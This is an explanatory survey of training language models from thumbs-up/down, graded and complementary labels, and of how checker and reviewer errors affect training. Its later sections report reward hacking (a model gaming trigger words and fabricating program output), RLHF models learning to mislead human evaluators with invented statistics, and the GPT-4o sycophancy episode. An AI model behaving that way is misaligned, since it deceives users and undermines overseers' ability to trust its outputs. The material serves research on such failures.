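Suppose the approved answer has a reward of −1 and the rejected one −3. The DPO loss is then 0.13. BCO's total loss is 0.63 when z is −2 and 1.36 when z is 0. Nearly all of the 1.36 comes from the approved answer, even though the model already ranks the pair correctly.

Negative rewards like these are normal. The log-ratio, averaged over the starting model's own answers, is never above zero, and it falls as the trained model moves away from the starting model. But KTO's z can't go below zero. When Jung and colleagues tracked z during KTO training, it fell to zero early on. The trained model stayed close to the starting model, as did one trained with BCO's loss and z fixed at zero. A model trained with full BCO moved about as far as one trained with DPO.

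KTO's reference point sometimes helps, though. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed it, scores fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and by 3.6 points on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. This is probably compatible with Jung and colleagues' result. They had already trained their model to imitate the approved answers, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the reference point, z, to approach zero after such training.

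KTO and BCO also treat surprising labels differently. As an approved answer's reward drops from the reference point to 5 below it, the answer's weight in the update falls from 0.25 to 0.007 in KTO but rises from 0.5 to 0.99 in BCO. KTO therefore largely ignores labels that strongly contradict the current model. That helps if the labels are misclicks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may also ignore examples that are necessary but hard to learn. When they swapped KTO's loss for a logarithmic one like BCO's, scores fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH. Jung and colleagues found BCO better than KTO on their own data, so neither treatment of surprising labels is always better.

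### How well binary labels train a model

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into one answer labeled approved and one labeled rejected. A model trained on these labels with KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO on the original pairs. When they kept only one answer from each pair, KTO still scored 50.0%. Discarding the pairings did no harm here, although KTO had no significant advantage over DPO on one of the two model families they tested at several sizes.

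Jung and colleagues compared BCO and DPO using HelpSteer2, which contains pairs of answers with helpfulness scores up to 4. For BCO, they turned a 4 into a thumbs up and anything lower into a thumbs down. For DPO, they marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen. BCO beat DPO on all four language models they trained, with GPT-4o as the judge, possibly because DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers even when they score only 2 and 1, while BCO trains it to avoid both. The lead on the Arena-Hard benchmark was small. One model won 31.4% of its comparisons after BCO and 29.5% after DPO, with a margin of error of about two points on each.

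Neither study used thumbs from real users, who may click thumbs down because the question was impossible, or click only when annoyed. Labels made from curated ratings and comparisons have fewer of these problems. KTO lets developers weight approved and rejected answers separately, and Ethayarajh and colleagues usually got the best results by giving approved answers at least as much total weight as rejected ones. They suggest giving rejected answers more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing excellent ones.

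### Other people's writing as thumbs down

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, applied these methods to adapting a model to one person. They counted that person's past writing as thumbs up and other people's writing as thumbs down, although nobody had rejected any of it. In all five writing tasks, plain KTO and BCO did worse than simply training on the person's own texts, measured by how many words the output shared with what the person actually wrote. Much of what other people write would suit this person too, and the thumbs-down labels wrongly penalized it.

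Their correction subtracts the part that doesn't belong. Suppose a share α of other people's writing would suit the user. If L_others is the average thumbs-down loss on other people's texts and L_own is the same loss on the user's texts, the loss on the truly unsuitable texts is

(L_others − α L_own) / (1 − α).

With this correction, the method beat KTO, BCO and ordinary training on all five tasks. The value of α comes from a rough estimate of how similar the users' texts are, and users who resemble others need a larger α.

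Ma and colleagues also found that unequal numbers of positive and negative examples can skew the reference point. Suppose positive examples have an average reward of 2 and negative ones −2. With equal numbers, the average over a batch is 0. With nine negatives for each positive, it is −1.6, close to the negatives' average. Keeping a separate running average for each kind and taking the midpoint restores 0. When the user had written little and there were 1.5 times as many texts from other people as from the user, the method without separate averages did worse than ordinary training on the user's texts.

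### What a cut-off discards

Suppose ten outputs have qualities of 1 through 10. A reviewer who approves everything above 5 gives five thumbs up and five thumbs down. These labels separate 25 of the 45 possible pairs, but they don't distinguish a 10 from a 6 or a 5 from a 1. A reviewer who approves only what is above 9 separates the best output from the other nine, but gives the 9 and the 1 the same label.

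| Labels | Pairs with different labels | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up above 9 | 9 of 45 | 0.47 |
| Thumbs up above 5 | 25 of 45 | 1.00 |
| Three levels (1–3, 4–7, 8–10) | 33 of 45 | 1.57 |
| Five levels of two outputs each | 40 of 45 | 2.32 |
| Full scores | 45 of 45 | 3.32 |

The first few categories recover most of the pairs. The best place for a single cut-off depends on how the outputs are distributed, so it isn't always the middle of the scale. In HelpSteer2, Jung and colleagues put the cut-off just below the top score. Because 39% of the answers still passed, each label carried 0.96 bits of information. The best cut-off also changes as a model improves. Once every output has a quality between 6 and 10, all of them pass a cut-off at 5 and the labels carry no information, while a cut-off at 9 still gives 0.72 bits per label.

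The number of bits in a label doesn't measure its importance. A flag that singles out the worst of the ten outputs has 0.47 bits, and it may be the one flag a developer needs. A cut-off for a safety decision should go where the decision changes, even if nearly every output falls on one side.

### A misalignment rate next to its cut-off

Safety researchers often score outputs from 0 to 100 and then report only the share below a cut-off. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined how well this works in research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and it was coherent enough to assess.

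Across 2,100 answers, the judge used only ten alignment scores. More than four fifths of the answers got either 20, which counts as misaligned, or 30, which doesn't. The misalignment rate of 27.7% depended mostly on how often the judge gave 20 rather than 30. If the judge had given 30 instead of 20 to 5% of the answers, the rate would have dropped by five percentage points, while the mean score would have risen by half a point on a scale of 100. When Nadaf simulated repeated samples from such scores, the change in the mean was an unbiased measure with reliable error margins, but the binary rate was fragile.

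Large effects still showed up with the cut-off. One intervention during training brought the rate from 27.7% to zero and raised the mean by 59.4 points. But a stable mean can still be wrong. Nadaf's simulation tested sampling error, not whether the judge scores as a person would. A mean can also hide rare, severe failures. A model that scores 90 on every answer has almost the same mean as one that scores 95 on 19 out of 20 answers and 0 on the other.

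Researchers who keep the scores can check how much the cut-off matters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports how an extra round of training affects misalignment, again with a language model as judge. Measured misalignment fell by 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and by 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40, because the training mostly removed answers that scored between the two. It fell at every cut-off, but anyone who had stored only the labels could not have seen how the size of the effect varied. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) includes this check in its benchmark and ranks the models again under fifteen combinations of cut-offs for alignment and coherence.

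### Ties and "slightly better"

Comparisons can have more than two categories as well. Llama 3's developers collected four strengths of preference, then merged the top two for training and discarded the rest, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, recount. They propose keeping every category by turning each label into a number Z between 0 and 1. "Better" becomes 1, "same" 0.5 and "worse" 0, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. The reward model then minimizes

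−Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the first answer's predicted reward minus the second's. The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = Z. A tie pulls the two rewards together, and "slightly better" pulls them to a difference of 1.1. A label of 1 has no such resting point and always favours a larger gap.

The average Z that annotators give a pair must equal the share of people who would prefer the first answer, a condition Liu and colleagues call marginal unbiasedness. If that share is 80%, annotators with two options say "better" 80% of the time, for an average of 0.8. Annotators who can also declare a tie might say "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40%, which also averages 0.8 because "same" counts as 0.5.

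The finer labels have the same average but vary less. For this pair, the variance of Z is 0.16 with two options and 0.06 with three, and it can be as low as 0.01 with five evenly spaced options. Tossing a coin that lands on "better" with probability Z turns a graded label into a binary one, so a binary label is equivalent to a graded label with unnecessary randomness added. The loss is linear in Z, so with unlimited data both kinds of label lead to the same reward model. With limited data, graded labels leave less random variation for the model to overfit. Liu and colleagues prove this by showing that Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random signs, is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones.

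The researchers tested the idea on about 80,000 comparisons. They used a large reward model to supply the "true" share of people who would prefer each answer, then generated labels with different numbers of categories from those shares. The table shows how often the reward models trained on these labels ranked answers correctly on a separate benchmark.

| Training labels | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
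|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, all four kinds of label came within a percentage point of one another.

A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Increasing the share from zero to 25% hardly changed Llama's accuracy on the separate benchmark and raised Gemma's by 1.7 points. At 50%, both models were slightly less accurate than with no ties. But models trained without ties were far too confident, and adding ties brought their predicted probabilities much closer to the true shares. Llama's error fell from 1.04 to 0.33, and Gemma's from 6.48 to 0.60. When every comparison was a tie, the models ranked answers no better than chance, because giving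 every answer the same reward fits such data perfectly.

The simulated labels met the unbiasedness condition by construction, but real annotators' labels may not. If annotators say "slightly better" about pairs on which 90% of people agree, giving that label a value of 0.75 pulls the reward difference towards 1.1 when it should be 2.2, and more data won't correct the error. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would agree, but annotators know their own opinion better than the population's. The choice of 75% is also somewhat arbitrary, since the lay summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 60%.

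Like choice rates, even a perfectly unbiased label would measure agreement rather than importance. Graded labels of this kind make a reward model more accurate, but they don't provide a common scale across prompts, as stated payments were meant to.

### When coarse labels still determine the fine answer

A developer who has only coarse labels can sometimes recover the fine ones. For example, one annotator might label a photograph "husky", another "dog" and another "animal". *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2021) proves that essentially any task learnable from fine labels is also efficiently learnable from coarse ones, provided the coarse labels are informative enough. The number of labels needed grows with the number of fine categories and with how much information is lost in the coarse labels.

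Suppose there is a finite set of categories. Let p list the probabilities of the fine categories, and let each column of M list how often one fine category produces each coarse label. The coarse labels then occur with probabilities q = Mp. They are "informative enough" if q always determines p, which is true exactly when the columns of M are linearly independent. In that case, no fine category's pattern of coarse labels is a mixture of the others' patterns.

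Suppose answers are bad, acceptable or excellent. If every reviewer clicks thumbs up for anything acceptable or better, "acceptable" and "excellent" have identical columns in the table M, and more data won't separate them. The developer can instead ask a random half of the reviewers whether the answer is at least acceptable and the other half whether it is excellent. If 70% say yes to the first question and 20% to the second, then 30% of the answers are bad, 50% are acceptable and 20% are excellent. Each reviewer still gives only one bit, but the developer needs M and must record which question each reviewer answered.

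If quality is a number, an assumption about its distribution can replace the second question. For example, if qualities follow a normal curve with a known standard deviation and 84% of outputs pass a cut-off at 5, the mean must be one standard deviation above 5. Fotakis and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for estimating the mean when each coarse label covers a convex region, such as an interval, and prove that the problem is computationally hard for some simple non-convex regions. *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (2026) works out when convex labels identify the mean. They may not when quality has several dimensions. For instance, the average warmth of the outputs can't be estimated from a label that depends only on accuracy if the two vary independently.

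### Learning from "not this one"

An overseer may know that one response would be wrong without knowing which is right. Machine learning researchers call such a judgment a complementary label. Suppose a model can answer a request, ask for clarification or refuse, and an overseer says only that it shouldn't refuse. If all three responses were equally likely to be right beforehand, the label gives 0.58 bits of information about which one is right, compared with 1.58 bits for naming the right one.

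Ishida and colleagues showed in 2017 that a classifier can learn from such labels alone, and *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018) extends the result to any loss function. Both assume that the overseer picks the excluded response at random from the wrong ones. With three responses, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that each is right, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ the probabilities that the overseer excludes each. A wrong response has an even chance of being the excluded one, so

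q_k = (1 − p_k)/2, and therefore p_k = 1 − 2q_k.

Let ℓ_k be the learner's loss if response k is right. The expected loss is Σ p_k ℓ_k, and substituting for p_k gives

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ − 2 Σ q_k ℓ_k.

The learner can therefore train on "not k" labels with the loss ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ − 2ℓ_k. For "not 3", this is ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ₃.

Suppose response 1 is right and the losses for responses 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0. The label "not 2" gives an estimate of 0.2 + 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.2, and "not 3" gives 0.2 + 1.0 − 3.0 = −1.8. Each estimate is far from the true loss of 0.2, but the two labels are equally likely, so the estimates average to 0.2. As in the correction for other people's writing above, subtraction removes a known contamination.

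The corrected loss can swing widely. With few examples, a flexible model can make it very negative by driving up the loss on whichever responses the overseers happened to exclude, without learning which response is right. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) describes this problem. A common remedy is to stop the loss from going below zero. The training loss is then no longer right on average, but developers can still use the uncorrected formula on held-out labels to choose between models. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019) covers the case where overseers exclude more than one response at a time.

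Overseers rarely exclude responses at random, because they tend to name the most obvious mistake. The learner can correct for this if it knows how often each right response leads to each exclusion and if the matrix of those rates is invertible, which is the same condition as for coarse labels. The matrix isn't invertible if, for example, overseers always say "don't refuse" both when the model should answer and when it should ask for clarification, because the learner then can't tell the two cases apart.

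### "Never" and "only if asked"

People sometimes want AI to follow rules with exceptions. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short descriptions by people in 75 countries of how an AI system should behave. One person wanted no aggressive or abusive language "unless expressly requested". Another wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Others gave absolute rules, such as never refusing to discuss a topic. The researchers conclude that binary comparisons lose these conditions, and the problem is at least as serious for a thumbs up or down on a single output.

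Suppose one person never wants insults, and another accepts them when a user has asked for a mock argument. Both click thumbs down on an insult nobody requested, so if the training data contain no requested insults, a learner can't tell which rule either person holds. A model that takes the prompt into account could learn the exception from binary labels, but it would need enough examples of both situations, and requested insults may be rare. An absolute "never" is even harder to learn, because a thousand thumbs down with no thumbs up would fit equally well with a rule whose exception hasn't come up yet.

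Pooling labels from different people makes this worse. Among the 229 respondents who mentioned how human an AI system should seem, 57% wanted it to seem human, 33% didn't and the rest had mixed views. A reward model trained on everyone's clicks would tend to learn the majority's preference and treat the others' objections as noise.

The survey has limits as evidence. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people stated conditional wishes, and the survey question invited respondents to describe how behaviour should vary with context. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote about 40 words each, and the researchers didn't train a model on any of the wishes. People's choices can also conflict with their stated rules. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, yet in two of 50 sampled conversations the user had picked the answer with the most factual errors.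 A click records what a person noticed at the time, which can differ from the considered preference they put in writing. After some of the thumbs down, a follow-up question could ask whether the answer would have been acceptable had the user requested it. This would separate "never" from "only if asked" and take one more click.

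## How wrong a yes-or-no signal can be and still train the right behaviour

A reviewer who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down can approve a bad output or reject a good one. Two numbers describe how often this happens. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the reviewer approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer approves. If an approval earns a reward of 1 and a rejection earns 0, a good output earns TPR on average and a bad one earns FPR. The expected reward gap between them is

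J = TPR − FPR.

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer, 0 for one who approves good and bad outputs equally often, and negative for one who approves bad outputs more often than good ones. Training usually compares outputs with one another, so it responds to the gap between these two approval rates rather than to the overall level of approval. A lenient reviewer who approves 90% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones has the same J as a harsh one who approves 60% and 10%.

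Most research on J is about automatic checkers, such as unit tests that run a program on a few inputs to see whether it works. The algebra depends only on the two error rates, so it applies equally to people. But it assumes that a judge's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the output is good, which often isn't true of people or checkers.

### The learning equation

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how J affects group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

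Let p be the chance that the model gives a bad answer to a prompt. For a large group, the derivation goes as follows:

1. The average reward is q = TPR − Jp, and the standard deviation is s = √(q(1 − q)).
2. Good answers therefore have an average advantage of Jp/s and bad ones −J(1 − p)/s, a gap of J/s.
3. Weighting each kind of answer by how often it occurs, training changes the log-odds of a bad answer at a rate proportional to −p(1 − p)J/s.
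4. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

With learning rate η, this gives

dp/dt = −η (J/s) p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, bad answers become rarer until they disappear.
- If J is zero, nothing pushes the model either way, and it drifts.
- If J is below zero, bad answers take over.

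If the model never gives a good answer, p stays at 1 whatever J is, because training has nothing to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly changed some of the test results to produce chosen values of J. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training.

| J | Correct programs approved | Wrong programs approved | Solved after training |
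|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was slightly negative. The collapse may have reinforced itself, because a deteriorating model may write longer answers, and the software gave no reward to answers over the length limit. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained with a J of 0.3 would eventually reach 20.8%.

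The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections, as the equation predicts when a model fails most of the time. If 87% of answers are wrong, s is smaller with a checker that never approves a wrong program than with one that never rejects a correct program. Learning is then about 2.3 times as fast in very large groups and 1.25 times as fast in groups of eight, the size used here. The advantage reverses if 87% of answers are right.

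### When errors change the destination as well as the speed

Rad and colleagues conclude that, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the size of a positive J affects only how fast training reaches its final result. Standard RLHF does include such a penalty. Their analysis shows that the model then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that a smaller J moves this point closer to the starting model. Random errors then lower the final quality too, and longer training doesn't fix this.

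A signal with a J of zero can still change a model's performance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. Some researchers suspect that the training method amplified useful habits the model already had, while others suspect that the model had seen the test questions before. Under either explanation, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that the labels were good.

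### One reviewer with a positive and a negative J

Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.5. Rad and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubles the number of training steps, which matches their equation when half of the model's answers are wrong. When only 10% are wrong, learning is about 2.9 times slower than with a perfect reviewer, and when 1% are wrong, it is about eight times slower, because the reviewer's mistakes then outnumber the real failures.

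As the reviewer gets less accurate, the number of labels needed for a reliable result grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and answers that show their working are correct 10 percentage points more often than others. A perfect reviewer would approve them 10 points more often, but this reviewer approves them only 5 points more often. The random variation in approvals is almost the same, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many labels, or 1/J² times as many in general. Twice as many steps would move the model as far on average as a perfect reviewer's labels would, but with more random error in the direction.

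Suppose some of the prompts ask about drug interactions, where wrong answers tend to sound confident and correct ones tend to be hedged. The same reviewer approves 70% of the correct answers to these prompts and 80% of the wrong ones. The table shows a possible batch of 1,000 answers.

| Answers | Correct ones approved | Wrong ones approved | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about drug interactions | 35 of 50 (70%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | −0.10 |
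| 900 others | 365 of 450 (81%) | 110 of 450 (24%) | 0.57 |
| All 1,000 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.50 |

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so on drug interactions it rewards the confident mistakes. If training made every drug-interaction answer wrong but raised accuracy on the rest from 50% to 95%, overall accuracy would rise from 50% to 85.5%, and a developer who looked only at the average would think the training had worked.

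Finding the problem takes more data than measuring the average. With 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the estimate of J has a standard error of 0.09, so an estimate of −0.10 could easily be due to chance. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 takes about 150 of each, and someone has to know which answers are correct. A developer who did find the problem could reverse the labels on those prompts and get a J of +0.10.

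A negative J on some prompts doesn't always do much harm. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed every reward on 40% of mathematics questions, so J was −1 on those and +1 on the rest. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a separate benchmark, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. The reversed questions were chosen at random, so the model had no way to recognize them, and the skills it learned from the other 60% carried over. Questions about drug interactions are easy to recognize, so a model can learn to behave differently on them.

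### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct. The chance of a systematic error depends on something else about the prompt or the output, such as its format or a particular word, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid the error. The error rates and J then change during training.

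Researchers trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added different errors to a perfect checker. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the model stopped using that format. Systematically approving wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50 and the model stopped improving.

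In two other tests, the checker approved any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model's true accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%.

If 20% of ordinary answers are correct, their average reward is 0.2, while answers with the trigger word always get 1. Training therefore favours the word regardless of its effect on accuracy. Once every answer contains it, all rewards are equal and learning stops. The effect on accuracy depends on what else the model writes when it uses the word. Answers beginning "Certainly!" still contained mostly sound arithmetic, but to use "python", the model wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up the output.

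This is hard to predict from the error rate before training. If only 1% of wrong answers contained the trigger at first, J would start at 0.99. A checker with a higher error rate can even do less harm. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse when the checker wrongly accepted some answers on one side of the true value. When it accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, it only stopped the model from improving. Occasional use of a perfect checker helped, but it had to be used on every second step to prevent collapse.

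### Wrong approvals in ordinary test suites

Egashira and colleagues designed the errors they studied, so their results don't show how much harm a checker's errors would do in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 programming tasks from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per task. These tests always accept the same wrong programs. Zhang trained a second group on the same tasks with about a hundred extra tests per task, and fixed the main hypotheses and the analysis in advance.

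After 400 steps, the models trained with the extra tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out tasks. The upper confidence bound was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set for a harmless result. Wrong approvals made up 8.8% of all rewarded programs, but the rate was 45.9% on the tasks that an earlier check had marked as leaky and 2.1% on the others. That check only required sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests.

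About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). In most of the other cases, the extra tests were at fault. Still, the models didn't learn to produce more such programs during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the first family of models did 1.6 points worse with the original tests than with the extra ones. Zhang found this only after seeing the data, and it didn't clearly recur in the other two families. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might find more to exploit.

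Gupta and Joshi report a sharper contrast between average accuracy and the range of problems solved, in models trained with their own most common answer counted as correct. Three such models, taken together, lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a checker that works without reference answers, as most human reviewers do. It wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. As the models it judged became stronger, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%. At 17%, its J could not have exceeded 0.17 even if it had approved every correct answer. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and breaking results down by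 category. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Models that learn to persuade their evaluators

When the judges are human, persuasive writing can be the trigger. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard training makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to evaluate each one and could run their own tests.

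The researchers used three reward signals. One imitated people's judgments of such arguments, another came from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, and the third rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. After training, evaluators approved 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs, but the models were correct hardly more often than before.

| Reward signal | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | All judgments that were wrong, before and after |
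|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

If half of the outputs are correct, a reasonable assumption for a choice between two answers, J equals 1 minus twice the overall error rate. By this formula, J fell from 0.14 to −0.17 in the first row and from 0.18 to 0.04 in the second. Training had made the evaluators' approval nearly useless or worse, although they tried at least as hard as before.

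The trained models invented statistics, picked out supporting quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so flaws in the reward probably caused the misleading behaviour.

The evaluators also stated how confident they were, but keeping that information would not have protected a developer, because they became more likely to approve, with full confidence, answers that were wrong. Both models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators had little time. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more detailed feedback would have been harder to fool.

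### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

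A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users among the new reward signals. OpenAI considered this signal useful in general, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs data can be informative on average but have a negative J when a user wants a bad idea confirmed.

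OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. The results were good, as one would expect if users reward agreeable answers in tests as they do in training. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns like these block a release.

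The case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

### Giving less weight to updates that could easily reverse

The sign of an answer's advantage determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely, so a wrong sign changes the answer's probability in the wrong direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), which relies on each answer's sign only as far as the reward model supports it.

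Their reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers h, its features, and computes the reward as a weighted sum w·h plus a constant. With h̄ as the average features of the group, an answer's advantage is A = w·(h − h̄). Changing the weights w by a distance ε can change A by at most ε‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that could reverse the sign is therefore

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

For each batch, the method

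1. calculates Δ for every answer,
2. sets ε so that a chosen fraction of the answers have a Δ below it, and
3. multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ before updating the model.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers each lie a distance of 2 from the group's average features. An answer with an advantage of 0.6 has a Δ of 0.3 and a weight of two thirds, so its advantage shrinks to 0.4. An answer with an advantage of 0.1 has a Δ of 0.05 and a weight of −1, so its advantage becomes −0.1. Because Ono and colleagues let the weight go below zero, their method discourages the most doubtful answers when the reward model rates them slightly above average and encourages them when it rates them slightly below.

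They tested it with another model in place of the human. A large reward model filled this role when training the smaller language models, and GPT-4.1 Nano did when training the larger ones. This judge labelled the comparisons used to train the reward model and evaluated the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's output to a human-written reference.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary method | Best of three other remedies | SignCert-PO |
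|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and took hardly any extra time. It helped most when the reward model was small or was trained on few comparisons. Some of the leads are within the variation between runs, and the researchers tuned every method using the final judge, which a developer with only the flawed reward model couldn't do. With a very small penalty for drift, SignCert-PO collapsed like the ordinary method.

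The formula for Δ assumes that only the final weights w are uncertain, but it also predicted fairly well which signs would survive random changes to the whole reward model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. However, a stable sign can still be wrong. If reviewers consistently prefer warm answers, the reward model will learn that preference, and a warm answer that gives the wrong dose may have a large Δ and keep nearly all its weight. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because the same judge's preferences defined both the training labels and the right answer.

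### Learning without a known link between reward and choice

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry curve to turn choices into sizes. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid the curve by asking only which of two versions of a system is better. In each round, their algorithm

1. adds a small random change v to the system's parameters,
2. runs the old and new versions and asks for N comparisons between batches of D runs from each,
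3. takes a majority vote, and
4. moves the parameters in the direction v if the new version wins, or −v if it loses.

A single random direction is a poor guide to the direction of steepest improvement. But when the vote is correct and the change is small, the step has a positive component along that direction, so many steps add up to progress.

The curve that links reward to choice can have any smooth shape, as long as a larger advantage always makes people more likely to choose the better option, equal options split evenly and swapping the options reverses the odds. The curve must also rise at zero, so that small differences affect the choice at all. Under these conditions and some smoothness in how parameters affect performance, Zhang and Ying prove that the system approaches a point where no small change would improve it. Their bound on the remaining slope is proportional to

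√d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√k · N^¼) + √ε_D),

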